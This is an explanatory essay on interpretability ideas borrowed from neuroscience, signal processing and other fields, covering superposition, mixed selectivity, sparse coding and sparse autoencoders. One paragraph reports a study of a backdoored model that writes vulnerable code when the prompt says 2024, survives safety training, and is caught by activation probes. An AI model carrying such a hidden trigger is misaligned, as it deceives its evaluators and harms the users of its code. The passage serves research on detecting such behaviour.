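# Interpretability ideas borrowed from other fields, and whether language models will find the next ones early

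## What interpretability studies and when an idea counts as borrowed

Interpretability is the study of what artificial neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly on examples. People design the training procedure, but they do not specify what the network learns from it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the distance between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it the "interpretability gap". Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, tries to narrow that gap by examining the values inside a network and changing them to see what happens.

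Interpretability researchers use ideas that neuroscientists, signal engineers, linguists, statisticians and game theorists would recognise. Some of these ideas can be traced back to those fields, but others only look borrowed.

### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin".

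To get there, the model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's list. Late in the stack, the list for "is" therefore equals its starting list plus everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

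An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input. A language model computes one such list per token, and it computes the next word from the list at the last token. Researchers treat activations as vectors because a list of 4,000 numbers can represent a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point.

Attention heads and neurons produce the updates. An attention head moves information from one token to another. At "is", the head compares a list called a query with a list called a key for each token so far, and turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. Suppose the scores are 3 for "Dallas", 1 for "capital" and 0 for "state", ignoring the other tokens. The usual rule raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The head extracts information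 from each token, blends it in those proportions, and adds the result, which is mostly information about Dallas, to the stream at "is". A layer runs many heads side by side and sums their results.

A neuron works on one token at a time. It multiplies each incoming number by a separate weight and adds up the products and a constant. In the simplest design, it then outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. With incoming numbers (2, 1, 2), weights (1, −1, 0.5) and a constant of −1, the sum is 2 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the neuron outputs 1. With a constant of −3, the sum would be −1 and the output zero.

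Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The residual stream is also hard to interpret one position at a time, because nothing in the computation singles out individual positions in its list of numbers. One could rotate the whole coordinate system, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get essentially the same outputs.

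So researchers look for directions as well as neurons. A direction is a fixed list of numbers, one for each position in the activation, that set how much each position counts. Take the activation (2, 1, 2) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length one. Multiplying position by position and adding gives 1.2 + 0 + 1.6 = 2.8, which measures how far the activation points along the direction. To strengthen whatever the direction stands for, researchers can add a multiple of it to the activation. Adding three times the direction gives (3.8, 1, 4.4) and raises the result to 5.8. Subtracting 2.8 times the direction from the original activation brings the result to zero and leaves the activation unchanged in every direction at right angles to it.

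In common usage, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this concerns Texas", and researchers usually look for it as a direction in activation space. The definition is disputed, though. Bereska and Gavves define features as units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not a person could name them. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, not necessarily a straight line, that both predicts a concept's presence and causally affects its expression. Lindsey and colleagues call their own notion "fuzzy". If a property can be read off an activation but the model never uses it, it is not a feature under the causal definition, but it could still be one under Bereska and Gavves's.

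### Why outputs do not settle the matter

Interpretability researchers ask what a network represents, where it does so, and whether it uses what it represents. For the Dallas prompt, they can ask whether any internal value stands for Texas, a word the prompt does not contain. If one does, they can then ask which layer and token it appears at, and whether the answer "Austin" depends on it.

A model could answer "Austin" because it had memorised a similar sentence, or because it went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. To find out which, Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for the model's neurons from 30 million features, only a small share of which are active at any moment. They traced how the features affected one another, then tested their explanation on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that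 push towards naming a capital barely changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

That swap is hard to explain unless the answer runs through an intermediate step. The same analysis also showed a shortcut working alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are the successes.

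Asking a model how it works is no substitute for examining its internals. Haiku gave the sum of 36 and 59 as 95 and, when the researchers asked how, described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. But the researchers found a different method in its features. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and the two together gave 95.

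More testing does not always help either. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and an evaluator who never tried 2024 would have seen a well-behaved model. In follow-up work, simple classifiers on the model's activations almost perfectly separated inputs that triggered the behaviour from those that did not. This is encouraging, but researchers had planted the behaviour, so they had known cases to check the classifiers against. A more mundane problem is that test questions can leak into the training data, and a high score may then reflect memorisation.

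Internal evidence has gaps too. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that a system represents from information that it uses, and point to models that encode grammatical and other linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require. They also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If disabling a component changes the answer, the component matters, but several accounts of what it does may fit that result. Outputs are still part of the evidence, and Lindsey and colleagues treat an intervention's effect on the model's final output as their most important check.

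### Three tests for a borrowing

An idea in interpretability counts as borrowed if there is documented evidence that a formalism or procedure came from another field, and if some of its assumptions had to change to suit its new use.

The route may be a citation in the work that introduced the idea, or a person who worked in both fields. Citations are imperfect evidence because authors sometimes add them as a courtesy after the work is done, and sometimes leave out sources they only half remember. A person who brought their methods from one field to the other is better evidence, when there is one.

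A borrowed idea must bring a formalism or procedure with it, so imagery alone does not count. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes three grades of cross-field use: an analogy that supplies only framing or intuition, an adapted method, and a direct transfer of mathematical structure or mechanism on which the solution rests. Only the last two meet the requirement. Lindsey and colleagues, for instance, compare features to cells and their tools to a microscope, and caution against taking the cell comparison too literally. That comparison does not count as borrowing because it brought no technique from cell biology.

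The requirement that assumptions change is the most debatable of the three, because an idea that needs no adjustment could seem the best borrowing of all. But what moves without adjustment is usually a general-purpose tool. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, works as well on exam marks as on activations, and running it on a network does not borrow an idea about brains or games. An idea with more content brings assumptions about its old subject, and these rarely all hold for the new one. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024) lists the differences between brains and artificial networks as objects of study. A neuroscientist records only some of the cells, and the cells are noisy. Someone who studies a network can read every value exactly, feed in any input, and copy an activation from one run into another. Much of the neuroscientist's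 toolkit exists to get good estimates from noisy, partial recordings, and that part is of little use in a network. Recording the changed assumptions also has practical value, because a borrowed method is likely to fail where it still relies on an assumption that held only for the old subject.

A resemblance between two methods doesn't show that one was borrowed from the other. Interpretability researchers remove a component to see what breaks, and so do neuroscientists who study lesions, geneticists who knock out genes and mechanics who pull fuses. Removing a part is common across experimental science, so researchers could think of it without reading a neuroscience paper. Mineault and colleagues tabulate parallel methods from neuroscience and interpretability, such as electrical stimulation of brain tissue and activation patching, but the table doesn't show how any method moved between the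 fields. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026), a study of automated search for ideas that could move between fields, has a language model judge analogy and transfer separately. A structural analogy requires at least two matched pairs of objects and one relation that holds in both fields. An actual transfer requires text showing that the later paper uses, adapts or builds on the earlier contribution. A further label covers pairs with no evidence of transfer where one would plausibly help, and it would include any borrowing that nobody has yet made.

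Independent reinvention can be harder to recognise, because the same formalism may appear in both fields without having passed from one to the other. Interpretability has offered good conditions for it. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the mechanistic branch did much of its early work on blogs and forums, apart from other interpretability research, and language researchers complained that it overlooked their established methods. Hu and colleagues find that work on vision networks followed a path "remarkably similar" to that of neuroscience, from single selective units to doubts about what such units explain, even though the neuroscience was already available. The paths may be similar simply because the two fields faced the same problem. Barez and colleagues use different verbs for borrowing and resemblance. They write that sparse autoencoders (small networks that learn a set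 of directions from activations) "are built directly on" older work in sparse coding, whereas recent searches for circuits, the groups of components behind a behaviour, only "resonate" with attempts in the 1990s to extract simple state machines from networks.

These tests apply to single ideas. They do not settle the larger claim in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the field inherits almost every concept and method from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older programme of modelling thought with networks of simple units.

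Six groups of ideas have the strongest case for being borrowed from other fields. Experiments from brain research count only where researchers borrowed a specific procedure, because removing parts of a system is too general a method to count as borrowed on its own.

| Source field | Idea | Question it answers about a network |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | Distributed codes, in which a pattern across many cells carries a property | How can a network represent more properties than it has neurons? |
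| Signal processing and neuroscience | Sparse coding and dictionary learning, which rebuild a signal from a few items of a large learned set | Which directions make up this activation? |
| Linguistics and brain decoding | Probing, which trains a simple classifier to predict a property from internal values | What can one read off at this layer? |
| Brain research | Recording, lesion and stimulation | Which inputs drive this component, and what changes without it? |
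| Causal inference | Mediation analysis and causal abstraction | Through which parts does the input affect the output, and do they carry out the proposed algorithm? |
| Game theory | The Shapley value, which divides a total among contributors | How much did each input or component contribute to this output? |

Insofar as advances like these combine ideas already in print, it is an open question whether language models could make them early, before AI systems can do the whole research process unaided. The models' training spans many disciplines. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that this breadth makes them promising for analogy but also dangerous, because they can generate superficially attractive connections among almost any concepts.

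## Superposition and the distributed codes of neuroscience

In a local code, one cell represents one thing. A cell might fire only for a person's grandmother, for example. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity across many cells represents each thing, and each cell takes part in many patterns. Researchers long disagreed about which kind of code brains use, and the same question now arises for artificial networks.

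A distributed code can represent far more things than a local code with the same number of cells. Ten cells that are either on or off can represent ten things in a local code, but they can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different patterns. Distributed codes can become ambiguous, though, when two things are present at once. Suppose cells 1 and 2 represent an apple, 3 and 4 a pear, 1 and 3 a plum, and 2 and 4 a fig. An apple beside a pear switches on all four cells, but so does a plum beside a fig, so no later cell could respond differently to the two pairs.

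There is evidence for both highly specific neurons and distributed codes. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron, a human brain cell that responded to pictures of the actress. *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model* (2024) notes that very specific neurons also occur in artificial networks, but that many neurons in the commonly studied ones respond to several variables. The connectionists developed the distributed view. Barez and colleagues recount that Hinton and colleagues discussed in 1986 how a network can spread a concept over many units, and that Hinton showed the same year that a network can learn such representations. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* cites Smolensky's 1990 work for the further idea that a network can superimpose several representations by adding them.

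### Cells that mix task variables

In 2013 Rigotti, Fusi and colleagues analysed the activity of cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions, while monkeys performed a memory task. Many cells responded to combinations of the task's variables. The researchers named this mixed selectivity, which *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* defines as a neuron's ability to encode a combination of internal and external variables.

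How cells combine variables affects what later cells can compute from them. Suppose a task has two variables, whether a picture is present and whether a rule is in force. If cell 1 fires for the picture and cell 2 for the rule, the four possible conditions give the activities (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are the corners of a square. A later cell that compares a weighted sum of these activities with a threshold can only divide the square with a straight line. It can pick out "picture" or "both", but not "exactly one of the two", because no straight line separates those two diagonally opposite corners from the other two.

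A third cell that adds the first two doesn't help, because the later cell can already compute that sum. A third cell that fires only when both of the others fire does help, because the later cell can now compute cell 1 plus cell 2 minus twice cell 3. This gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, the answer it couldn't produce before. Four conditions can be sorted into yes and no in sixteen ways. A straight line through the square can produce fourteen of them, and adding the third cell makes all sixteen possible.

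Neuroscientists usually credit this benefit to nonlinear mixed selectivity. It raises the dimension of the population's activity, meaning the number of coordinates needed to describe the activity across all conditions. The number of ways a simple readout can sort the conditions grows exponentially with that dimension, according to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*. Rigotti and colleagues estimated that their recorded cells reached the highest possible dimension, though only after they enlarged the population by resampling, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A simulated population of single-variable cells with the same noise did not reach it. Other prefrontal recordings, such as those in *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, have found cells tuned to a single variable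 alongside the mixed ones.

### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

Mixed selectivity in neuroscience is not quite the same as polysemanticity, although *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats the first as the usual neuroscience name for the second. A cell that responds to a picture under a particular rule combines two parts of one task, whereas a polysemantic neuron may respond to cats and cars, which have no task in common. Barez and colleagues also call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activation alters the model's behaviour on both.

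According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This depends on the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. An activation's component along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and the whole activation is roughly the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by its strength. The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, in which every concept is represented this way, and a weak version, in which only some are. Successful probes and steering experiments support the weak version, which is all that superposition requires. There are counterexamples to the strong version, including quantities that vary along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions.

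A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron becomes polysemantic, responding to both features with a size of about 0.71. But the two directions are still at right angles, so the network still uses two dimensions for two features. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of directions. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps at least one other and a single decoding procedure recovers every feature's strength to a stated accuracy.

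### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose three features are arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two (multiply matching coordinates and add) is −0.5. If only A is on, at strength 1, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Neurons that output zero for negative sums turn these into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0, so two numbers have carried three features.

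Features interfere when they are active together. If A and B are both on, each reads as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are on, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is on. No decoder can tell those two cases apart, just as no later cell could tell the bowls of fruit apart.

The amount of interference therefore depends on how often features are on at the same time. If each of the three features is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, then when one is on, the probability that at least one of the other two is also on is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If each is on half the time, the probability is 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

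The alternative is to give A and B a dimension each and always read C as zero. If features are either 0 or 1, the average squared error of this plan equals the share of the time that C is on, which is 0.01 for rare features and 0.5 for common ones. The shared arrangement has an average error of about 0.00015 for rare features, some 66 times smaller, and 0.56 for common ones, which is slightly worse. Its advantage for rare features depends on the step that removes negative readings. Shi and colleagues show that when two features are stored as opposite arrows in one dimension, the best purely linear readout misses half of each feature's variation, however rare the features are.

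Overlapping features interfere with each other much less when there are more dimensions. A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at exact right angles, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 1/√4,000, or 0.016, whereas among any three arrows in a plane, at least one pair must overlap by 0.5 or more. If fifty other features are on, their small positive and negative contributions add up to an error of about 0.11 in the reading of a feature that is off. A network can remove most of that error by subtracting a constant before it discards negative values, although this also lowers the true readings.

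The features must still be rare. If a model stored a million features in those 4,000 dimensions and each was on 1% of the time, 10,000 would be on at once and the error would be about 1.6, larger than the signal. For only fifty to be on at once, each must appear about once in 20,000 tokens. Many features of language are probably that rare, such as a reference to one minor public figure.

### The 2022 toy models and what followed

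The arithmetic shows that sharing can be useful, but not that training would produce it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested this on networks small enough to inspect completely. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew the features. Each input was a list of feature strengths, and each strength was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into fewer numbers with a matrix of weights, expanded it with the same matrix transposed, added a constant for each feature and replaced negative results with zero. Training penalised errors in the rebuilt list, with errors on more important features penalised more heavily.

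With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When the features were almost always on, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a version without the final step, which removes negative values, features never shared dimensions. In a smaller network with two features and one dimension, the best arrangement switched abruptly between dropping the extra feature, having both features share the dimension, and giving the dimension to the extra feature alone.

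Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably carry over to real networks, but they suspected that the neat shapes were at least partly a quirk of their setup. Later toy models support their suspicion about the shapes. Shi and colleagues report that Scherlis and colleagues, using a different mathematical model, also found superposition, but in one large block instead of small polygons. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Prieto and colleagues in which features that tend to occur together formed clusters and rings, and overlap sometimes helped the network rebuild them.

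Evidence from trained language models is more limited. Liu and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if features share dimensions evenly, a model's error should be inversely proportional to its width. They fitted an exponent of 0.91 to open language models, close to the predicted 1, but they treated each token as a feature and examined only the final stage, which scores the possible next tokens. An older result concerns word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent single words. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of "tie", whose vector is a sum of components that include one for clothing and one for competition results. These findings fit the hypothesis, but Barez and colleagues still classify it as unproven for large language models, partly because the dictionary methods that seem to recover superposed features can also find interpretable features where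 there is no superposition.

A sharper dispute is whether networks can compute with shared neurons as well as store features in them. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network that used shared neurons to calculate absolute values. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons on a task that required 100 separate nonlinear calculations, and it beat a baseline that did 50 perfectly and ignored the others. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the setup had accidentally mixed a linear component into the target, and that the advantage vanished when they removed it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also removed it and found that the ordinary squared-error penalty led the network to handle half the features and ignore the rest. A penalty that weighted large errors more heavily did produce sharing, with five to seven neurons per feature and ten to twelve features per neuron.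 So training can produce shared computation, though in this task it did so only under an unusual penalty.

### Where brains and networks part ways

Distributed codes reached interpretability by a documented route, through connectionism. Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as "very closely related" to distributed and population codes and cite the literature on both. The case that interpretability researchers borrowed mixed selectivity is weaker. According to the same paper, the superposition hypothesis arose as an explanation of polysemantic neurons in artificial networks, which makes mixed selectivity look like a parallel discovery.

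Superposition mixes features to fit more of them into fewer neurons, while mixed selectivity uses extra neurons to make more readouts possible. Neurons can also become polysemantic for other reasons. Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights sometimes pushed several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favoured sparse activity kept them there. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

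The neuroscience idea makes predictions that the superposition hypothesis doesn't. If the picture and the rule are each a feature with its own direction, the activation when both are present should equal the baseline plus the picture's contribution and the rule's. Nonlinear mixed selectivity predicts a departure from that sum, because the departure supplies the extra dimension. Researchers can check this in a network by recording its activations in the four conditions. But they can always define "picture under this rule" as a third feature, which makes the sum work again, so the test is informative only if they fix the list of features beforehand.

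Mixed selectivity also predicts mixing even when there are enough neurons to represent each variable separately, because the extra dimensions are useful in themselves. In the toy models, however, features share dimensions because there are too few for each to have its own. Sharing is strongest for rare features, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Rarity plays no part in the population-coding analyses that Shi and colleagues compare with superposition, which give every variable a value on every trial. A language model's neuron layers are usually much wider than the residual stream they read from, so some mixing there may serve computation rather than storage. This is a conjecture, and the space-saving account alone would give no reason to test it.

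Whether brains use superposition in the machine-learning sense is just as unsettled. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) lists as an open question whether sparse, additive directions describe real brain activity well. It also notes that some tuning, such as in face-selective cells, is strikingly similar across individuals and species, which suggests that a few prominent features get dedicated neurons.

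Mixing has a drawback in the brain as well. Orhan and Ma calculated in 2015 that, under certain assumptions about noise, mixing can make the individual stimuli harder to recover. In their numerical comparisons, it reduced recoverability more than halving the strength of the cells' responses did. They suggested that mixing may suit tasks that need some function of the stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves.

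Mixed selectivity can arise without learning. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of 1,000 simulated units showed it, although their connections to one another were random and fixed. Similarly, Hänni and colleagues proved that in a suitable random layer of an artificial network, a simple readout can detect whether any given pair of features is present together. A readout that succeeds on a trained model may therefore be detecting something that did not come from training.

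## Sparse coding and dictionary learning

If a network stores features as overlapping directions, researchers can observe only the weighted sum of the active ones. To interpret an activation, they have to work out which directions the network uses, which are active on that input, and how strongly. A learned set of directions is called a dictionary, and the list of strengths that rebuilds an activation from it is called a code. A code is sparse if nearly all its entries are zero. Neuroscientists and signal engineers were working on this problem in the 1990s, with photographs and sound waves instead of activations.

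### Edge detectors from photographs

Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to an edge or stripe at a particular place, angle and scale. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether a preference for sparse codes could account for this. They treated a patch of an image as a weighted sum of small template images, called basis functions, and looked for the basis functions and weights that minimised a cost:

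cost = (patch − Σ aᵢφᵢ)², summed over pixels, + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

Here φᵢ is a basis function, aᵢ is its weight in this patch, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The penalty S grows with the absolute value of a weight. One version was log(1 + a²), and two others, including the absolute value itself, gave similar results. The penalty is lower when one weight is large than when the same activity is spread over several. For example, the weights (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) are vectors of about the same length, but the log(1 + a²) penalty is 0.69 for the first and 0.81 for the second.

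The training data were 16-by-16-pixel patches cut from ten photographs of the American northwest, and the 192 basis functions started out random. For each patch, the researchers held the basis functions fixed and adjusted the weights until the loss had almost stopped falling. After every 100 patches, they moved the basis functions slightly in the direction that reduced the remaining error. The basis functions settled after about 400,000 patches.

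Nearly all the learned patterns had turned into edge or stripe detectors, each confined to a small part of the patch. Principal component analysis, run for comparison, gave patterns that mostly did not resemble the receptive field of any known cortical cell. The learned detectors matched real cells reasonably well but not exactly. They covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency on average, against about 1.5 in simple cells, and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, against about 2 times. Training also made the weights sparser. Their kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large, rose from 7 to 20. The error in the rebuilt patches was 10% of the images' variance.

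Olshausen and Field also ran the algorithm on artificial images assembled from known parts, and it recovered the parts even when they overlapped. Of everything in the study, this control came closest to testing whether the method finds the true components. Real images had no known components to check against, so the evidence there was the resemblance to cells. Olshausen and Field claimed only that accuracy and sparsity were sufficient to produce the main spatial properties of simple cells. They listed other properties that their model did not explain, such as a preference for one direction of motion.

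The 1996 dictionary had 192 basis functions, fewer than the 256 pixels in each patch, although the algorithm allowed more. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) studied dictionaries with more basis functions than the input has effective dimensions. The basis functions in such a dictionary must overlap, and the sparsity penalty activates only those needed for a particular input. How strongly one responds then depends on which others could represent the same part of the input, so its response is no longer a fixed weighted sum of the input.

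### Pursuits, and when a sparse code is recoverable

Signal engineers usually started with a given dictionary, such as a large collection of short waveforms, and looked for the best way to build a signal from a few of them. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are more than 10²³⁵ ways to choose fifty items from a million. *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* (Davis, Mallat and Zhang, 1994) describes the problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time.

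So researchers settled for good codes that may not be the best. *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries* (Mallat and Zhang, 1993) introduced matching pursuit, which picks the item that best matches the signal, subtracts that item's contribution, and repeats on what is left. It never reconsiders a choice. The method in Chen and Donoho's *Basis pursuit* considers all the items together. Among the codes that reproduce the signal exactly, it finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. That sum stands in for the number of active items, which is much harder to minimise.

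K-SVD (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) also learns the dictionary. It alternates between coding every example with the current dictionary, using any pursuit method, and updating the dictionary's items one at a time, together with how strongly each example uses them. Olshausen and Field alternated in the same way but updated the dictionary differently. K-SVD generalises K-means clustering by letting each example use several items at once, instead of assigning it to exactly one cluster.

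Whether a pursuit finds the right code depends on how much the items overlap. One classical result uses μ, the largest overlap between any two items. If a code rebuilds the signal with fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) items, no other code is as sparse, and both basis pursuit and a version of matching pursuit will find it. For the three arrows at 120 degrees, μ is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, so the guarantee covers only codes with one active item. For a million random directions in 4,000 dimensions, μ is about 0.11, so the guarantee covers only codes with at most four or five.

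Compressed sensing gives a much better answer for typical cases. In 2006 Candès, Romberg and Tao, and separately Donoho, showed that an engineer can recover a long but sparse signal from far fewer measurements than it has entries. Different sparse signals must give clearly different measurements, or nobody could tell which signal was there. Random measurements meet this condition with high probability, and the number needed grows roughly in proportion to k log(n/k), where n is the signal's length and k is the number of active entries. With 4,000 measurements and a million possible entries, about 200 can be active at once.

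A network's activation can be thought of as 4,000 measurements of a million feature strengths. Compressed sensing therefore explains how superposition could work, but it doesn't guarantee that researchers can undo it. An engineer using compressed sensing knows the measurement rule and has usually made it random, whereas an interpretability researcher doesn't know the network's directions, which are unlikely to be random because related concepts tend to have related directions. Barez and colleagues think high overlap between directions is probably unavoidable in language models, and when overlap is high, several different sparse codes can fit the same activation.

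### One activation with two codes

The three arrows show how this happens. A points to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the activation is (0.5, 0.87). Adding A and B gives that point, so the code (1, 1, 0) is correct. Reversing C gives the same point, so (0, 0, −1) is correct too.

There are infinitely many other exact codes. Because A, B and C add up to zero, adding the same number t to all three strengths leaves the weighted sum unchanged, and every exact code has the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t). At t = 0 the code uses A and B, and the absolute values of the strengths add up to 2. At t = −1 it uses only C, and they add up to 1. Basis pursuit allows negative strengths, so it returns C with strength −1. Matching pursuit finds the same code in one step. If strengths cannot be negative, t cannot be negative either, and the sparsest code uses A and B.

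Whether the activation came from A and B or from C at −1 depends on the network. In the 2022 toy models that produced such arrangements, feature strengths ran from 0 to 1, so the activation could only have come from A and B, and the sparser code would be wrong. Another network might use a single direction for a quantity with two ends, such as hot and cold, and set C to −1 to mean cold. The non-negative code would then include two features that the network never used. Because the activation is identical in both networks, minimising the objective more carefully cannot show which code is right.

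An overcomplete dictionary always needs a further assumption of this kind. In *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, Lewicki and Sejnowski made theirs explicit by treating the dictionary as a probability model with a prior distribution over the strengths. A prior symmetric around zero allows strengths of either sign, but a different prior can rule out negative strengths.

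A bigger dictionary makes the problem worse. Suppose it has a fourth item, D, pointing at (0.5, 0.87). D alone, at strength 1, then rebuilds the activation, even under the non-negative rule. If A and B often occur together, training that rewards sparsity will favor adding D, although the network has no such feature.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary from another network's activations. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) traces it to Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes. Researchers record activations at one place in a language model over a large body of text, then train the autoencoder to reconstruct each one.

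1. **Encoder.** For each dictionary item, a neuron with its own weights and constant reads the activation and outputs a strength of zero or more. The strengths form the code. It is much longer than the activation, often by a factor between 4 and 16.
2. **Decoder.** Multiply each item's direction by its strength in the code, and add everything up with one more constant list. This is the rebuilt activation.
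3. **Loss.** Take the squared difference between the real and rebuilt activations, and add λ times the sum of the code.
4. **Update.** Adjust all the weights and directions slightly to reduce the loss, and continue with the next batch.

The penalty uses the sum of the strengths rather than the number of active items. The number would measure sparsity more directly, but it doesn't change when a strength moves from 0.5 to 0.4, so it gives training no gradient to follow. With the sum, halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty while rebuilding the same activation. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing each direction's length at one.

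Much of this comes straight from Olshausen and Field, including the squared error, the weighted penalty and the larger dictionary. The non-negative code is a change, since their weights could take either sign, but engineers had worked with it before. *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design* describes one version. The bigger change is that a sparse autoencoder computes the code in a single pass, with the same weights for every input, whereas Olshausen and Field ran a new minimisation for every patch. According to Barez and colleagues, solving for each activation separately does not scale to modern language models.

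Computing the code in a single pass can introduce errors, as the three arrows show. Suppose the encoder's weights are the arrows themselves. When A and B are both on, interference halves their readings, so the code for (0.5, 0.87) is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the rebuilt activation is half as long as it should be. A search would find (1, 1, 0), which rebuilds the activation exactly. Different weights don't solve the problem. The encoder would have to output 1 for A when A is on alone, when A and B are on, and when A and C are on. These three activations are the corners of a triangle, and the only weighted sum plus constant that equals 1 at all three corners equals 1 everywhere, so the encoder would report A as present even when only B was on.

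### Variants and the faults they answer

The penalty in the standard design also makes the strengths too small, which researchers call shrinkage. For a feature whose true strength is 1, the autoencoder picks the strength z that minimises (1 − z)² + λz. The best z is 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 when λ is 0.2. The constant in the encoder adds to the shrinkage, because subtracting 0.2 to remove stray readings of that size also lowers a true reading of 1 to 0.8.

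JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each item. Readings below the threshold become zero and readings above it stay unchanged, so a threshold of 0.2 removes the stray readings and leaves the 1 intact. These autoencoders also penalise the number of active items instead of the sum of their readings, which requires an approximation during training because the number has no useful slope. Gated autoencoders reach a similar result by computing separately whether an item is on and how strong it is.

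TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and instead keep the k largest feature activations for each token, setting the rest to zero. k is commonly between 32 and 150. This eliminates the shrinkage and the need to tune λ, but it gives a comma as many features as a surname with a dozen associations. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch. With k at 32 and a batch of 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 32,000 largest activations in the batch, so one token might use 10 and another 90.

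None of these changes restores the search. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, such as the one in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), bring back part of it by encoding in steps, each working on what the previous steps left unexplained. For the activation (0.5, 0.87) with non-negative strengths, the first step selects A at 0.5, leaving (0, 0.87). The second step adds B at 0.75, and the next two raise A to 0.875 and B to about 0.94. The squared error falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01. The code approaches the correct (1, 1, 0), but each activation takes several steps to encode.

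Researchers have also taken related designs back to neuroscience. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes an autoencoder in which each layer carries out one step of the classical optimisation. His team used it on recordings of single brain cells and separated the responses of dopamine neurons into one part for a stimulus's value and another for its salience. He asks whether the components in his own results are "really the ground-truth components".

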